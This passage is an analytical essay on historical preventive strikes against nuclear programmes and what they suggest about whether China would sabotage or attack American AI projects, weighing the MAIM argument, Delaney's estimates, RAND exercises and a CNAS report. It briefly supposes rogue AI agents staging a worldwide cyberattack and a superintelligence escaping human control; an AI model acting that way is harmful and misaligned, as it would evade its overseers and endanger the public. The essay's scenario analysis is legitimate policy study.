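President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb more than his experts did. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), which draws on declassified documents, cites an adviser's recollection that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Yet for his first two years in office, nobody in the government had thoroughly studied what a Chinese bomb would change.

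In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme, or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and predicted that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. The Americans then considered acting without him. Taiwan proposed commando raids, and Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men to a site as distant as Baotou would be shot down on the way. In December, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. It needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

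Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in 1963 that a few Chinese nuclear bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he added that an attack on China's nuclear facilities might delay the program by only four or five years. American intelligence might not have found all the targets. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

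The gaps in American intelligence were worse than Johnson knew. Analysts assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that Johnson thought China might never be able to complete. On 15 October 1964, the day before China tested its bomb, CIA scientists predicted a test within six to eight months.

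President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers had decided a month earlier that they would rather let China's nuclear test happen than launch an unprovoked attack alone. They would consider bombing the nuclear sites only if the United States and China were already fighting. Johnson agreed. He was campaigning as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War.

Kennedy's worst fears did not come true. China's neighbours did not give in to it, and an American president visited Beijing within eight years of China's first nuclear test. The fear that other Asian countries would also develop nuclear weapons was better founded, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Burr and Richelson think an attack on China's nuclear programme would have done far more harm than good.

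In terms of the threshold calculation, American officials put p, the chance that the weapon was coming, at nearly 1. They held back because they had come to see L, the loss it would bring, as tolerable, and r as small and temporary. Chinese leaders who became certain that the United States would gain an advantage in AI might therefore still decide to live with it. But a decisive advantage would by definition be much harder to live with than a few Chinese bombs were for the United States in 1964.

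### The Soviet threat of 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union, which had refused to join the Americans, was threatening China's nuclear sites. The two countries had been fighting on their border since March 1969. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. China already had nuclear weapons, probably a few dozen, but few ways to deliver them.

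Historians disagree about how serious the Soviet threat to strike China was. Fuhrmann says that Moscow seriously contemplated a strike, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether it meant to carry out its threat. A strike might have missed some of the weapons and could have led to a long war against the world's most populous country. Moscow also had reason to worry about the American reaction, since Nixon did not want to see China crushed.

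The Chinese leadership took the threat seriously enough to meet the Soviet prime minister at Beijing airport in September and agree to border talks. In October it sent many senior leaders out of Beijing and put the armed forces on alert, in case the talks were a cover for a surprise attack.

Moscow therefore got negotiations without dropping a bomb. But it also gave China a strong reason to improve relations with the United States, and by 1972 the Soviet Union faced both of them. A Chinese threat against American data centres could similarly bring Washington to negotiate while uniting other countries against Beijing.

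### Attacks on countries without the bomb

Israel has been much more willing to attack. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor that France had supplied. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to build bombs and bring about another Holocaust. His advisers were less sure, and the heads of Mossad and military intelligence opposed the raid. Begin thought he had little time because the reactor would soon be fueled, and bombing it then might spread radioactive material over Baghdad. He also expected the opposition not to order the attack if it won that month's election.

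The consequences seemed bearable. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do little to Israel. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The United Nations condemned it, but Israel suffered no lasting penalty.

The benefits are less clear. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid turned an unfocused Iraqi effort into a determined secret one. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States did not bomb some Iraqi nuclear sites because it did not know they existed or where they were. Osirak is therefore a warning about r, because an attacker can destroy its target completely and still leave the larger danger in place.

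In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor with North Korean help, and asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought a strike would be militarily easy but would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor itself and kept quiet about it, and Syria did not retaliate. The silence helped, because leaders find it easier not to respond to an attack their public has not heard about.

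#### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. It made them spin at harmful speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months. Hackers linked to Iran later attacked American banks, but the sabotage did not lead to war.

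The United States tried to do the same to North Korea at about that time, Reuters reported in 2015, but failed because it could not reach the isolated computers. North Korea already had nuclear weapons, so the report suggests that a nuclear arsenal protects a programme much better against bombs than against covert sabotage.

Sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed commanders and scientists, and the United States joined nine days later by attacking three sites. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb, though it had far more highly enriched uranium than a civilian programme needed. Israeli leaders said they could not wait and, as with Osirak, acted because they feared what the programme might become.

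Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel but answered the American strikes with only a limited attack on an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. By early March 2026 the United States and Israel were attacking Iran again, in a longer war that closed the Strait of Hormuz and saw Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf. A planner judging by the first war might have concluded that attacking Iran was fairly safe, but Fuhrmann had listed the closing of the strait among the dangers of such an attack more than a decade earlier.

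American estimates of how long the 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to two years, and international inspectors could no longer account for much of the enriched uranium. The strongest air force in the world could not be sure what it had achieved against a handful of known sites, so Chinese planners should doubt what a few missiles could achieve against the American AI industry.

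### What the numbers show

Famous attacks can mislead because people forget the programmes that nobody attacked. To avoid this, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear sites in a state without nuclear weapons. They then tested which conditions made either more likely.

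Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states act when they feel gravely threatened, and are then willing to accept substantial costs. In the version they published in 2010, attacks and serious plans to attack are more likely if the two countries have fought before, if the target is highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverge. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Fox and colleagues later reran the data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict. This shows that the calculation is sound, but not that the explanation is right.

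The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree about a great deal, so this sounds alarming for them. But the finding about retaliation covers only targets without nuclear weapons. The United States has nuclear weapons, so Iraq's failure to deter Israel in 1981 is no evidence that China would ignore the threat of American retaliation now.

The likely consequences of an attack have also deterred leaders in individual cases. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials feared that the world would condemn them. In 1994 the United States planned to bomb North Korean nuclear sites. Secretary of Defense William Perry later said that the government had been "prepared to risk a war", but it made a deal instead. Fear of the consequences may matter most when leaders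 make the final decision, after their government has already funded plans for an attack and taken them seriously.

The finding about autocracy is also hard to apply. It reflects what the attackers believed, and most of them were democracies or had a particular dictator to fear. The Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to find American democracy reassuring, especially if it thinks the United States wants to spread democracy.

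### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to reverse a change in the balance of power. American aircraft had photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba that could reach much of the United States. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. His aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even.

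Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how much the missiles mattered militarily. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara thought they did not change the strategic balance at all, because the Soviet Union could already hit American cities and the United States had far more nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs thought they changed it substantially. Kennedy said afterwards that the missiles would have appeared to change the balance, and that appearances contribute to reality. A government can therefore risk nuclear war over a deployment that its own defence minister considers militarily unimportant.

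The risk Kennedy accepted looks much too high by the threshold calculation, in which even the more alarmed leaders should accept no more than a 7 per cent chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 1,000. One possible reason is that w includes only the risk that acting adds. Kennedy thought inaction was dangerous too, because he expected Khrushchev to challenge him over Berlin next. Chinese leaders might reason the same way if they expected an American advantage to lead to a war over Taiwan.

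Kennedy was nevertheless careful about how he acted. An air force general told him that bombing might destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles, but the rest could still be fired. Kennedy chose the blockade, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The danger was greater than Kennedy knew, because the Soviet forces in Cuba also had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Americans learned of these weapons only much later.

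The comparison with AI is limited because Kennedy had many advantages. He knew what the missiles were and roughly when they would be ready. The United States had overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba and a much larger nuclear arsenal. He could stop ships on their way to the island, whereas China could do nothing comparable to a data centre in Texas. The missiles were also few enough for Khrushchev to withdraw.

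Khrushchev's position was closer to the one China might face. He was well behind the United States in long-range missiles, and putting shorter-range ones in Cuba could quickly narrow the gap and protect an ally. He took a great risk to avoid a lasting disadvantage, but he did it by secretly improving his own position, not by attacking American missiles. A Chinese government in his place might take similar risks with theft, secret AI projects or new nuclear deployments.

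### China's own wars

China has several times used force because its leaders thought that waiting would make things worse. The table shows four cases.

| Year and opponent | What worried Chinese leaders | Opponent's nuclear weapons | How China limited the fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950, the United States in Korea | American troops were approaching the Chinese border | About 300 | It called its troops "volunteers" and fought only in Korea |
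| 1962, India | Indian troops were setting up posts on disputed land | None | It declared a ceasefire after a month and gave up much of what it had taken |
| 1969, the Soviet Union | Soviet forces were building up on the border, and had just invaded Czechoslovakia | Thousands | It ambushed a patrol on one river island |
| 1979, Vietnam | Vietnam had allied itself with Moscow and invaded Cambodia | None, though its ally had thousands | It announced a limited aim, kept its air force out of combat and left within a month |

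China's entry into the Korean War is the best evidence that it might risk war with the United States. Mao Zedong had a much weaker army and no nuclear weapons, and some of his colleagues wanted to stay out. He expected an American army on the Yalu River to threaten China's industrial northeast for years and to be able to attack whenever it chose, so he preferred to fight it in Korea. China had warned through the Indian ambassador that it would intervene if American troops entered North Korea, but Washington didn't believe it. By its own count, China lost nearly 200,000 soldiers.

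Mao, however, was responding to a visible threat, as American troops were moving towards his border week by week. He also had an alliance with the Soviet Union. An attack on data centres in the United States would be a response to a far less visible danger, and it would mean striking American soil, which Mao never came close to doing.

The border ambush of March 1969 is more worrying in one respect, because China's leaders badly underestimated how far the Soviet Union would go. They probably meant the ambush as a limited show of resolve that would make the Soviet Union more careful. But by August Moscow was threatening China's nuclear sites, and in October many senior Chinese leaders left Beijing. Leaders planning a "limited" strike on American AI could make the same mistake.

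*Power Shifts and Escalation*, a study by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel of China's territorial disputes since 1949, finds that China used force in only six of 23. Most of these uses of force came when China's bargaining power was declining and it expected further decline. China was fairly willing to compromise when its position was secure. Fravel measures bargaining power by how much of the disputed land each side held and how well it could project military power there.

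This resembles the theory of preventive war and is a reason to take a possible Chinese attack seriously. But Fravel's study covers disputes over land, so it excludes the Korean War, and the 1979 war was only partly about territory. Leaders also can't observe that American AI is about to weaken their nuclear deterrent as directly as they can locate an Indian outpost on a map. Mao and Deng Xiaoping, who made these decisions, had both fought in wars, and China has not fought a major one since 1979.

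China has also put up with serious military weakness for long periods without going to war over it. It had no missile that could reach the whole United States until the early 1980s, and for about two decades after that it had only around twenty, all slow to fuel. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States might soon be able to destroy Russia's or China's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. China responded to its vulnerability by building mobile missiles, submarines and later hundreds of new silos. These decades are probably a better guide than the Korean War to how Beijing would treat a gradual American advance in AI, though a sudden advance would not leave time for the same response.

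### What carries over to AI

A nuclear programme and an AI industry both offer advantages that may arrive within a few years and are hard for a rival to measure. In both cases, leaders' fear can exceed what analysis supports, as Kennedy's did. The other lessons of the nuclear cases apply less well to AI.

Civilian ownership would give American AI laboratories little protection, because attackers have cared more about what a site could become than about its legal status. Osirak was a civilian reactor under international safeguards, and the Iranian power station that Iraq repeatedly bombed in the 1980s was being built to produce electricity. The Gulf data centres that Iran hit in 2026 belonged to a private company.

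But American AI is part of ordinary life in a way that nuclear plants were not. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs visible buildings, whereas military and civilian AI are often the same thing. Bombing Osirak hurt nobody outside Iraq except its French suppliers, but bombing a large American data centre could disrupt banks and hospitals in many countries, including some whose support China would want.

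American AI also has no single site that an attacker could destroy to stop it. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each had one essential nuclear site when Israel attacked, whereas setting back a more developed programme requires hitting several. American AI is more like Iran's programme than Iraq's, and the knowledge behind it is much more widespread.

The military effect of AI is far less certain than that of a bomb. After Hiroshima nobody doubted what an atomic weapon could do, so leaders argued only about when a rival would have one and how that rival would behave. Chinese leaders would also have to guess whether superintelligence could defeat their nuclear forces. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which applies this history to AI, suggests that such uncertainty could put leaders under especially strong pressure to act but could also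 discourage them from taking great risks. In the nuclear cases, uncertainty mostly discouraged action unless the target was weak. Israel acted against Iraq and Iran on doubtful evidence, while the United States held back against the Soviet Union and China even when its evidence was good.

#### A stronger, nuclear-armed target

The biggest difference is that China would be attacking a country at least as strong as itself, with thousands of nuclear weapons. Since 1945 states have rarely attacked such countries, and nearly always during wars that were already under way. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in 1991 and missed. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to destroy some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Both attackers were under heavy bombardment and had much less to lose by provoking their enemy than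 China would in peacetime. According to the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026), no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has believed that dominance was achievable or safe. This suggests that China would be rash to count on controlling the fighting, but also that it has less reason to fear an American president would gamble on a first strike.

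Research on declining powers also suggests that the weaker side is not usually the attacker. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that states most often start major wars when they are militarily dominant but expect a deep decline. He thinks a second-ranked state may also start one when there are only two great powers, because it has just one opponent to defeat. *Unfair Fights*, a statistical study of rivals seeking nuclear weapons, finds that the risk of conflict is greatest when a much stronger state faces a weak but rising one, with little special danger as the two become equal in strength. If these findings apply to AI, they support RAND's judgement that an attack to keep a monopoly is more likely than an attack to prevent one.

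Japan in 1941 is the most important counterexample. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and the Japanese navy had enough for perhaps two years. Japanese leaders knew that American industry was far larger and that they would probably lose a long war. They attacked anyway because their position was getting weaker and the American terms required them to give up most of their conquests in China. They hoped to win enough in the first months to make the United States accept a settlement. American chip restrictions are much less painful than the oil embargo was, since they do not threaten to bring China's armed forces to a halt. But if Chinese leaders came to see the restrictions as part of an attempt to weaken China permanently, they might reason as the Japanese did, though unlike the Japanese they would have to consider American nuclear weapons.

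Rivals have also found a way to make such attacks less likely. In 1988, after the crises over Kahuta, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. The agreement has survived a war and several serious crises. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China make a similar promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Listing AI facilities would be harder, because a data centre's use can change overnight and companies may not want a foreign government to know which of their buildings matter most.

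## What analysts and war games predict

No government has attacked a nuclear-armed rival's AI projects to stop that rival from dominating the world, so predictions about China rest on arguments, simple models and exercises with human players. These predictions differ partly because they concern different events. For example, an analyst who expects Chinese cyber sabotage and one who expects no war could both be right.

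### The argument for MAIM

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known prediction, and Wildeford and Delaney break its argument into four steps. If only one country had superintelligence, it could dominate all the others, even those with nuclear weapons. China would rather risk war than let the United States dominate it, so it would threaten to disable American projects. The United States would rather limit its AI than fight China. Both countries would therefore hold back, avoiding both a war and an all-out race.

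Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM both as a forecast of what governments will do and as advice on what they should do. This has confused the debate, because a reader may think China should not threaten American laboratories and still expect it to.

#### Would superintelligence bring dominance?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that dominance depends on how far ahead the leader is. The gap may stay small, because AI has so far advanced fairly steadily and China could probably steal what it could not build. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the gap could widen very quickly in an "intelligence recursion", when AI does all the research without human help. A lead of a few months today would then be a poor guide to the lead a year later.

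This answers the point about the gap well, but China would still have its nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja write only that a state with superintelligence "might even undermine" nuclear deterrence, and the difficulties of a disarming strike make that very uncertain. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* presents a more sceptical case, in which AGI changes war less than people expect and preventive conflict is unlikely to the extent that policymakers share this view. But they may not share it, and Chinese leaders would act on their own beliefs.

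China might also fear an American superintelligence that nobody controls. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion would make this more likely, since people would barely supervise the design of each new system. American promises of restraint would not ease this fear. Suppose the more alarmed leaders in the threshold calculation see a 10 per cent chance of such a disaster, count it as a loss of 100, and expect an attack to remove 80 per cent of this danger too. They should then prefer attacking to never attacking if the chance of an American advantage is above about 0.21, down from 0.32. But the attack would remove this danger only if Chinese laboratories did not later build an uncontrolled superintelligence themselves.

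#### Would China risk war to prevent it?

Chinese leaders would have to know that the United States was about to dominate them and be willing to fight over it, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either condition would hold. Governments consider training an AI model legitimate business and a missile strike on a data centre an outrage. For MAIM to work, they would have to treat the largest training runs almost as acts of war.

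Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and need little justification to do so. They assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the importance of AI as American ones. They also expect attitudes to change, as attitudes to nuclear weapons did; mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

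This makes it quite likely that China will prepare cyberattacks on American laboratories, but is much weaker evidence that China would risk war. An agency can break into a company's network routinely, but only the top leadership could order a missile strike on the United States. Attitudes may also change too slowly. The United States took about twenty years after Hiroshima to adopt "assured destruction" as policy, and an intelligence explosion might leave Chinese leaders only a few months.

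War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat that would call for extreme measures. It suggests that such evidence may be scarce partly because the Party regards AGI as a possible source of rival political power, which gives Chinese technologists reason not to promote it even if they privately expect it soon. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence that they doubt AGI is near than silence from American technologists would be. But leaders who hear few warnings about AGI are also less likely to become frightened enough to attack.

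MAIM's critics and supporters also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND call threats to sabotage a superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Which side other countries see as the aggressor could affect how they respond to an attack. They would be more willing to punish China if they regarded American AI as ordinary commerce, which they probably would because most of them use it.

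#### Would the threat stop the United States?

Rehman and his co-authors argue that the United States would lose its superintelligence project if it obeyed a Chinese threat, and also if it ignored the threat and China attacked, so it might as well go ahead. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute likewise argues that sabotage would not be damaging enough to deter a determined country.

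Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to the United States, stopping is worth 0, and losing the project to sabotage is worth −10 because of the wasted money. If Chinese sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, racing is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12, which is better than stopping. Sabotage would deter the United States only if it worked more than about 91 per cent of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja would limit the threats to especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion. The United States could then comply and keep the rest of its AI industry, which might be worth 30. If racing puts the whole industry at risk, complying is better, because racing is still worth only 12. But if sabotage would stop only the forbidden research, racing is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (30 − 10) = 36 and is the better choice. To deter the United States, China would therefore have to threaten damage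 well beyond the project it objected to. A larger attack would carry a greater risk of war, and American leaders would have less reason to believe that China would carry it out.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to deter. A country that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and its rivals could infer from the protection that it had hostile aims. MAIM critics such as Frelinger and Mueller, by contrast, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient because they think this would help to prevent a war. If Washington took their advice and Beijing accepted Hendrycks and Khoja's argument, Washington might bury its data centres to reduce tension, and Beijing might see this as evidence of a bid for dominance. A company might also bury a data centre simply to protect it from attacks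 like the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres.

#### Is nuclear deterrence the right comparison?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would survive the attack, and enough of them would reach their targets. Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, and each side knows that the other understands all this. Wildeford and Delaney think four of these conditions clearly don't hold for AI (an obvious line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and the other three may not.

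Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test because MAIM relies on disabling a rival's project before it becomes dangerous, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, rather than on retaliation. They add that sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it, since a laboratory that expects unexplained failures has less reason to invest.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM need not meet every condition of nuclear deterrence, but Iran is an awkward example. They were writing in September 2025, three months after the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites, and by the following March the two countries were fighting a longer war. If preemption goes this way against a much weaker country with no nuclear weapons, China has little reason to feel encouraged to try it against the United States.

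Another of their examples also supports their critics. To show that vague threats can work, they note that American generals have suggested a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that no rival has tested how destructive an attack would have to be to provoke one. But the same threat, which may have protected the American power grid from countries such as China, could protect American data centres too. The possibility of such retaliation is Wildeford and Delaney's main reason for doubting Chinese threats of sabotage. Before attacking, China's leaders would have to decide that American domination was worse than the risk of nuclear war.

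Several critics also warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, whether or not governments adopt their advice. They claim that escalation is "unavoidable" if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. This seems too strong, because in the threshold calculation rational leaders hold back whenever they consider an American advantage unlikely enough or an attack dangerous enough.

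### What racing implies

Katzke and Futerman start from the same premise as MAIM but conclude that the United States should not race. The belief that superintelligence brings dominance makes racing attractive, but it also gives China a reason to attack.

An American official who tells Congress that a crash programme has a 50 per cent chance of producing a decisive advantage is also telling Beijing that p is 0.5. That is well above 0.32, the level at which the more alarmed Chinese leaders should prefer attacking to never attacking. The official can't consistently use a high figure to justify the spending and a low one to dismiss the danger of a Chinese attack. The official could consistently argue that China would be frightened but still not attack, because it could not do enough damage or would lose too much in the war that followed. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore shows that China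 would have a motive to attack, but whether it would do so depends on r, w and W.

Their recommendation of mutual restraint depends on each country preferring it to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think both countries do, because a lone racer still risks war or losing control of its AI. This makes the situation a trust dilemma. Suppose each country gets 10 if both hold back, 7 if it races alone, 3 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Each should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above 50 per cent. If a country got 12 for racing alone, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each would race even if it were sure the other would not.

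Better inspections could solve the trust dilemma by letting each country see that the other was holding back. They would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where a country that knew its rival had stopped would be even more tempted to race. A threat of sabotage could help there. If it lowered the value of racing alone from 12 to 7, the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. This may be the best case for MAIM, because the threat would support an agreement instead of replacing one. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar argument when they describe deterrence as a path to cooperation. Each country would still have to believe that the other would carry out the threat against a cheat and would not attack a country that kept its word.

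### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney's three estimates in the IAPS essay multiply to about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will work. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect the Communist Party to fall, or China to stop being a great power, if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

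The first two figures multiply to 42 per cent, but this is not an estimate of the chance of war, because Delaney counts any Chinese action that causes a six-month delay, from hacking to nuclear explosions, and considers the milder actions much more likely. This would include a long campaign of cyber sabotage that killed nobody, but not a missile strike that destroyed one data centre and started a war if American research recovered within five months.

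The figures also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.42 × 0.4) that Chinese attacks delay American AI and the United States does not back down. This is closer to an estimate of a dangerous confrontation, but the United States might repair the damage and carry on underground. Delaney does not estimate the chance of war, but if, for illustration, a third of these confrontations became major wars, the chance of such a war would be about 6 per cent.

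His definition also excludes the outcome MAIM's supporters would like best, in which the United States slows down after a warning and China doesn't have to attack anything. The chance that Chinese threats hold back American AI could therefore be higher than his 25 per cent, even if all three of his figures are right.

#### Are the premises independent?

Delaney describes the three premises as "largely independent", but his figures can be multiplied even if they aren't, because each assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The final 60 per cent then has to reflect how the United States would respond in the particular situations that had led China to attack, and those situations may be unusual.

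Delaney himself notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose the United States would back down in 60 per cent of cases, and China attacks in 80 per cent of those cases but only 30 per cent of the rest. China still attacks in 60 per cent of all cases, but the United States now backs down after 80 per cent of the attacks.

The dependence could also work in the opposite direction. When superintelligence seems close, China has more reason to attack, but the United States also has more reason to complete its project. A president who would give up a project ten years from success might refuse to give up one ten weeks away. Suppose this cut the chance that the United States would back down after an attack to 40 per cent. The table shows the result, with Delaney's first two figures unchanged.

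| How the United States responds to an attack | China attacks and the United States backs down | China attacks and the United States does not back down |
|---|---|---|
| It backs down 60 per cent of the time, as Delaney estimates | 25% | 17% |
| It backs down 80 per cent of the time, because China chose its moment well | 34% | 8% |
| It backs down 40 per cent of the time, because success seems close | 17% | 25% |

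A confrontation is three times as likely in the last case as when China chooses its moment well, though China is equally likely to attack in both. Modest errors in the individual figures would also change the result. The 25 per cent would rise to 39 if all three figures were ten points higher, and fall to 15 if they were ten points lower.

The 70 per cent figure is the hardest to assess because it concerns what Chinese leaders will believe. It looks too high judging by what they have said so far. Delaney also admits that the Chinese establishment may continue to find it hard to take speculation about future dominance seriously, and that spying on American laboratories is much easier than predicting what an unprecedented technology will do.

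#### Chinese warnings

China has issued many "final warnings" that led to nothing, and Delaney thinks American leaders might wrongly dismiss a serious one as a bluff. Soviet citizens used to joke about "China's final warning" because Beijing had sent the United States hundreds of them over Taiwan from 1958 onwards. But China also warned the United States before entering the Korean War, and the United States ignored it.

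The gradual escalation that Delaney suggests might show that China was serious. But small attacks would also give the United States time to protect its data centres, which might make later, larger attacks less effective.

He doesn't claim that the United States should welcome any of this. Someone who thinks AI is likely to escape human control unless there is a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone more afraid of nuclear war would not. Those who accept that risk might want data centres in remote places, where China could sabotage them without killing many people. Those who would rather the United States raced might want it to protect its data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

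### What the exercises can tell us

RAND has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which people play American officials in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the format. Each scenario threatens American security or the American economy and also marks a step towards a world transformed by AI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads a discussion of what the crisis means for the United States and how it should respond.

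In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack and players must advise the president on a response. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. This is useful evidence about w, the added chance of war, because American officials could also blame the wrong culprit. They might retaliate little against a Chinese cyberattack that they mistook for an AI accident, or retaliate against China for a real accident that they mistook for an attack.

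Even good investigators could be quite likely to make such a mistake. Suppose China is behind one in ten such incidents, and investigators blame it for 90 per cent of the incidents it caused and 10 per cent of those it did not. Half of the incidents they blame on China would then be somebody else's doing.

These exercises provide hardly any evidence about what Beijing would do. The players advise an American president, so they never have to decide whether to attack American laboratories. Americans who played the Politburo would show mainly what Americans think Chinese leaders are like. They would also know that nobody would die and that their own jobs were safe, whereas Chinese leaders who lost a war might lose theirs. Retired Chinese officials would be better players, but they might hesitate to reveal their country's real thinking to a foreign research institute.

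A few games without an attack are also weak evidence that China would hold back. If five teams played China and each had a 45 per cent chance of attacking, all five would still hold back about one time in twenty. It would be more useful to give the same players several versions of one crisis, changing only the reported progress of American AI, and see when they changed their minds. The result would still not be a forecast, but it would show which beliefs push people towards an attack.

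### An American proposal to plan strikes on China

*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), discusses attacking Chinese AI. CNAS is an American think tank with close ties to the government, and the paper's lead author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He recommends that American officials rehearse a crisis in which China is close to AGI, to find out when they would intervene and how. He also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first and opening diplomatic channels on AI with Beijing.

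The recommendations do not call for bombing, although the headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes that demand to Stokes. In the passages the article quotes, he considers sabotage and cyberattacks, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and describes missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option.

Stokes takes preventive strikes seriously. According to a commentary on 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site, the report's options include such strikes before China has AGI. Stokes also said at an online event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify them. The Joint Chiefs planned an attack on China's nuclear programme in 1963 that the United States never carried out, but Chinese officials who read the report can't be sure that these strikes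 would also remain only a plan.

CNAS also rejects the idea that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A country would first have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. An American analyst can therefore study strikes on a rival without being convinced that the rival is about to become dominant. Chinese planners could do the same, so evidence that they had studied attacks on American data centres would not prove that Beijing expected a decisive American advantage.

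#### The Chinese reply

A furious commentary in the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It pointed out that CNAS's founders include Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. It also warned that strikes on Chinese data centres could mean war between nuclear powers, and that some of the report's ideas might become official policy. The commentary on 华侨网 was calmer about the report's influence on policy and acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a government decision.

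The Global Times argued that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a "strategic threat". The same argument would apply to a Chinese attack on American data centres. A newspaper's position does not bind the Politburo. Beijing could claim that American AI had become a military danger, but this would be awkward after state media had called the same reasoning terrorism.

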